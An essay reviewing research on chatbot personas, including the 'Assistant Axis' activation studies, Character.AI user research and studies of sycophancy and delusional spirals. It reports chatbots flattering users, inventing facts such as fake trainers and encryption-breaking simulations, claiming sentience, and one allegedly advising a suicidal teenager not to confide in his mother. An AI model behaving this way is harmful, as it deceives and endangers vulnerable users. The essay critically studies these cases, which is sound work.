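In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this with three openly available models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the responses in which it took on the role, which gave one point per role in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then calculated the directions along which these points differed most.

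In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers, analysts and consultants. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant, the persona that appears when nobody assigns a role, was 0.03 from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions it was nearer the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end.

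Lu and colleagues then defined an "Assistant Axis":

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation across the other roles

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding multiples of it to the activations while the models wrote. When Alibaba's Qwen played an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it. Pushed away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Large pushes in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues also kept activations from falling below a typical Assistant level, which cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four tests of ability.

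These trained models therefore have one privileged character, the Assistant, even if base models do not. The model returns to it by default, and the largest difference among the other characters is roughly how far they are from it. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to two base models, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Developers seem to have made the Assistant partly from human characters already in the training text.

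Lu and colleagues conclude, though, that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant persona. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near it, but they drifted away when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them on AI self-awareness. Kevin Roose's questions to Bing about its inner life were of the kind that caused drift, although the study did not include Bing.

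The Assistant's place at the edge also depends on which other roles are included. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used only social roles, 75 in all, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. The main direction it found ran from individuals to institutions, and the default assistant sat in the middle or somewhat towards the institutions.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied what happens to the Assistant when a chatbot plays someone else. They used a tool that splits a small Google model's activations into "features", many of which have a recognisable effect on the text. Features for typical Assistant traits, such as offering help, were active in 81.8% of samples from the default Assistant and 56.6% of samples in which the model played a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog. For characters in stories that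 the model wrote, they were active in 2.2% of samples or less. A feature for validating the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every persona.

Danilov and colleagues conclude that these personas keep part of the Assistant and add to it, and a check on a second small model gave the same result. This is closer to an actor who plays many parts than the original simulator account would suggest. But the part that remains under Poppy is also a trained character, with a habit of reassuring people, and the features don't show a performer with something to lose.

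The Assistant may not be quite the same character in every language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated a separate Assistant Axis in 31 languages for one of the models that Lu and colleagues had used. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two separate runs in the same language scored 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili. Compared with English, Spanish scored 0.911 and Swahili only 0.378. Yoo and colleagues relied on machine translation that no human had checked, which may account for some of the gap.

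## What chat transcripts and users' reports show

In the experiments, researchers wrote the audience's part in advance. In ordinary use, users write their own part, and on some services they also write the chatbot's. On Character.AI, a popular service of this kind, users build characters, from pirate husbands to the Greek god Poseidon, and can publish them for other people to talk to.

### Users who direct

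*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 22,374 discussions from Character.AI's Reddit forum from October 2022 to March 2025. It describes users as both performers and directors. As performers, some users play improved versions of themselves, for example with the power to conjure up hot dogs, and others play a dragon or a ghost. One user who was already questioning their gender tried he/him pronouns with the bots, found it "amazing", and credits the site with the discovery that they were trans.

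Directing takes more work, because users write a definition of the character's personality and abilities and sometimes add sample dialogue. When a reply doesn't fit, they swipe for a new one, delete it, or rewrite it themselves and carry on as if the character had said it. One user had to write a plot summary every four messages because the bot kept forgetting that it wasn't supposed to be nice. Character.AI users have more control than the guests in Goffman's hotel, who could ignore the proprietor's greeting or complain if they found it too familiar, but couldn't have it redone until it suited them.

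The model does not always follow the user's instructions about a character. One user specified that a character was 5'3", as in the original story, and shorter than the user, who was 5'5". The character "still says he towers over you". Ma and colleagues note that towering over someone is a stock phrase in romance, and suggest that patterns in the training text outweighed the instruction. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. They also cite the case as an example of "AI agency", although the model's repetition of a stock phrase would be enough to explain it.

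Some users worry about another audience, the people they know, and give their personas false names in case somebody finds the chats. One planned to deny that a chat was theirs. This is impression management in Goffman's ordinary sense, with a human performer who can be embarrassed. The chats contradict the impression these users give to friends and family, so they work as a back region for that performance. The company that runs the chatbot can read them, though, so they are less private than they feel.

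Much of this Goffman reading goes beyond the study, which cites him once, on how a bot's replies can affirm the self that a user performs. The study's framework is Stella Ting-Toomey's identity negotiation theory, which holds that people establish who they are through communication, need some security and predictability to do so, and feel valued when others accept that identity. Ting-Toomey was describing people who adapt to each other, but Ma and colleagues found that users mostly corrected the bot, so "director" describes them better than "negotiator".

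The study used posts about chats from a single platform's forum, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coded most of them. The published percentages all imply a base of about 8,360 posts, so well over half of the 22,374 discussions seem to have contributed nothing to the themes. The researchers checked the model's coding on 400 posts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. Alpha was between 0.64 and 0.76 for three of the four topics but only 0.49 for emotion, where the model flagged 74 posts and the researchers flagged 33. The total of 4,432 posts about emotional attachment is therefore probably too high.

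Users' accounts of their chats can also differ from the chats themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom donated their chat histories. Of those surveyed, 11.8% named companionship as their main use, but 92.9% of the donors had at least one conversation that GPT-4o classified as companionship. The two figures measure different things, since someone who uses the site mainly for fun may still play one romantic scene, but a user's description of what they do there can still leave out much of what happens in the chats.

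### A robot who plays a doctor

In an early pilot, *Beyond pretend-reality dualism*, Höhn, Nasir and colleagues (2024) analyzed twelve dialogues, about 630 turns in all. They used two models that are now old, Vicuna and Mistral Large, and told each to be Robi, a robot from the planet Elektoria. Robi then played games such as doctor and patient with a human partner, so the model was playing a robot who was playing a doctor.

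The method, frame analysis, shares its name with Goffman's 1974 book on how people work out what kind of activity they are in. Höhn and colleagues took their coding scheme from a 1993 study of children's pretend play. The scheme records whether a speaker is acting within the game, setting it up, arguing about it or doing something else. They coded each turn twice, once for the Robi layer and once for the game inside it.

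In one dialogue, Robi proposes the doctor game, assigns the roles and asks, "What's wrong?" The human asks what the doctor is doing instead of describing a symptom, and Robi replies that the doctor is listening to the patient's heartbeat. Within a few lines, the speakers arrange the game, come close to playing it and go back to arranging it. In the outer layer, the coders counted all these lines as play.

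The coders also classed "What's wrong?" as an argument about the arrangements, though it could just as easily be the doctor's first line. Turns like that are hard to classify, so the modest agreement on the inner layer (an alpha of about 0.60) is not surprising. Two of the researchers were the human players, so the dialogues show that this kind of shifting can happen, but not how often it would happen with the children the team was designing the games for.

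The models were better at playing doctors than at playing animals, and when given the part of a family member, they sometimes talked about the family instead of speaking as that person. But they never described themselves as AI language models. Whenever the speakers left the inner game altogether, the coders judged that they were still in the outer game. If a user had got the model to stop playing the doctor, it would still have been playing Robi, a character the researchers had written in the system prompt.

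### "Yes, and yes"

Shanahan and colleagues compared chatbots to improvised theatre, where performers follow the rule "yes, and" by accepting what a partner offers and building on it. In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) argue that chatbots follow a worse rule, "yes, and yes". They say human improvisers also develop a scene through resistance, whereas a chatbot validates the user at every step. They call this affirmative narration. Their argument draws on literary close reading of Kevin Roose's full conversation with Bing, published excerpts from one man's chats with ChatGPT, and excerpts from lawsuits against OpenAI.

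In one exchange in the Bing transcript, for example, the chatbot accepted what each of Roose's questions assumed and added to the story. When Roose asked who had trained it, the chatbot named Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock names in textbook examples. It gave their surnames when he asked for them. When he then doubted that the names were real, the chatbot agreed that they were false and added that its trainers were hiding their identities from it.

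Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in May 2025 developing what he came to believe was a new mathematical framework. He named ChatGPT "Lawrence" because its personality reminded him of a British butler. When Brooks said that he had not finished high school, Lawrence brought up Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci. When he asked for a practical application, it produced simulations of breaking standard encryption and urged him to warn people. The agencies and companies he contacted did not respond, and Lawrence then told him that a national security agency was probably watching him.

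Roine and colleagues identify a familiar story template behind each of these turns: the lone inventor, the techno-thriller and the conspiracy. The templates give both the user and the chatbot a part to play. Lawrence can only be the loyal helper if Brooks is someone worth helping, so every line Lawrence delivers as the butler also supports Brooks's role as a genius.

Some of the lawsuits allege that the chatbot steered users away from people who might have spoiled this performance. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who later killed himself, told ChatGPT that he wanted to tell his mother how he felt. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it was "honestly wise" not to for now.

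Lawyers chose the excerpts in the complaints, and Brooks probably chose some of his. Roine and colleagues acknowledge both, and leave aside whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. Their claim that the same mechanisms are present in all conversations with such chatbots is less careful, because they selected cases that had gone badly. They also suggest that models learned these plots through training to maximise engagement, but a close reading can show only that a plot twist arrived just as Brooks began to doubt, not why the model produced it.

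*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses much fuller records, with 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm or whose families said they had. A model coded the messages, and its agreement with the researchers was moderate (a kappa of 0.566, on a scale like that of alpha). More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. Affirmation was therefore common throughout these logs, not only in the passages that journalists and lawyers quoted. But this sample also consists of people who came to harm, so it gives no rate for ordinary users.

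### Protecting the user's face

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbot replies with human advice, building on Goffman's concept of face, or favourable self-image. It defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. A reply can do this by affirming the user (positive face) or by avoiding any challenge or imposition (negative face). For example, when a user admitted to pretending to be broke in front of a girlfriend, GPT-4o credited the user with a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

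Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models, using GPT-4o to score the replies. On general requests for advice and on posts about clear wrongdoing, models protected the user's face 45 percentage points more often than people did. They had reported a similar gap for eight models a year earlier, in *Social Sycophancy* (2025). The general requests gave these results:

| What the reply does | Models | People |
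|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

The human baseline is harsh. Many of the human answers came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Anonymous commenters have much less reason to be tactful than people who meet face to face, so a comparison with friends talking in person might well find a smaller gap.

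Another test doesn't depend on that baseline. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. On average, models told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. Unusual moral standards alone would not explain this, because a model with such standards would still have picked a side. The rate was 15% for the Claude and Gemini models and 68% for the smallest Llama. All of these models are at least a year old.

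The chatbot's tact helps the user keep up an act, as the guests' tact helped the proprietor of Goffman's hotel keep up his. The chatbot can be more tactful than a friend would be, because a friend may also know the girlfriend and have to face her afterwards.

A chatbot could be tactful because of how it was trained, without trying to win the user's good opinion. Cheng and colleagues examined collections of paired replies that developers use in training, and found that the replies people preferred were slightly more validating and less direct. In one set of advice questions, 38% of the preferred replies were validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Training on such choices could make a model more flattering.

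Some of the same researchers then studied how such replies affect people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version ended up about 25% more convinced that they were in the right than those who got a more critical one, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. In a separate experiment with 801 people and invented conflicts, sycophantic replies still swayed participants who believed an AI had written them, and believing that a person had written them made no significant difference to either judgement. This bears on the dispute over whether describing a chatbot as a role-player protects users, although telling people that an AI wrote a reply is not quite the same as telling them that it is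 playing a part.

### The director's cut

Chat logs and posts are good evidence of how users stage a character and respond to it. They record what users write into a character's definition, what they name the characters, which replies they discard and which lines make them cry. But a log may not faithfully record the character's side of the conversation. On Character.AI, a line under the character's name may be the model's fourth attempt at a reply, or the user may have rewritten it.

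Users can stage a chatbot's apparent inner life in the same way. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. One user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted the message into successive conversations, revising it along the way. The chatbot eventually said that the user had "built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". The log shows how the user and chatbot arrived at this claim, but contains no independent evidence that it is true. Displayed "thinking" would not settle the matter either, because it is also text for the user to read.

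A chatbot's admission that it was playing a role is no better as evidence. Brooks eventually described his discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him it was a convincing but false story of the kind language models can generate. When he confronted Lawrence with this, Lawrence agreed that "a lot of what we built was simulated". The admission was correct about the mathematics, but Lawrence had been agreeing with Brooks for three weeks, and Brooks had again made the claim first.
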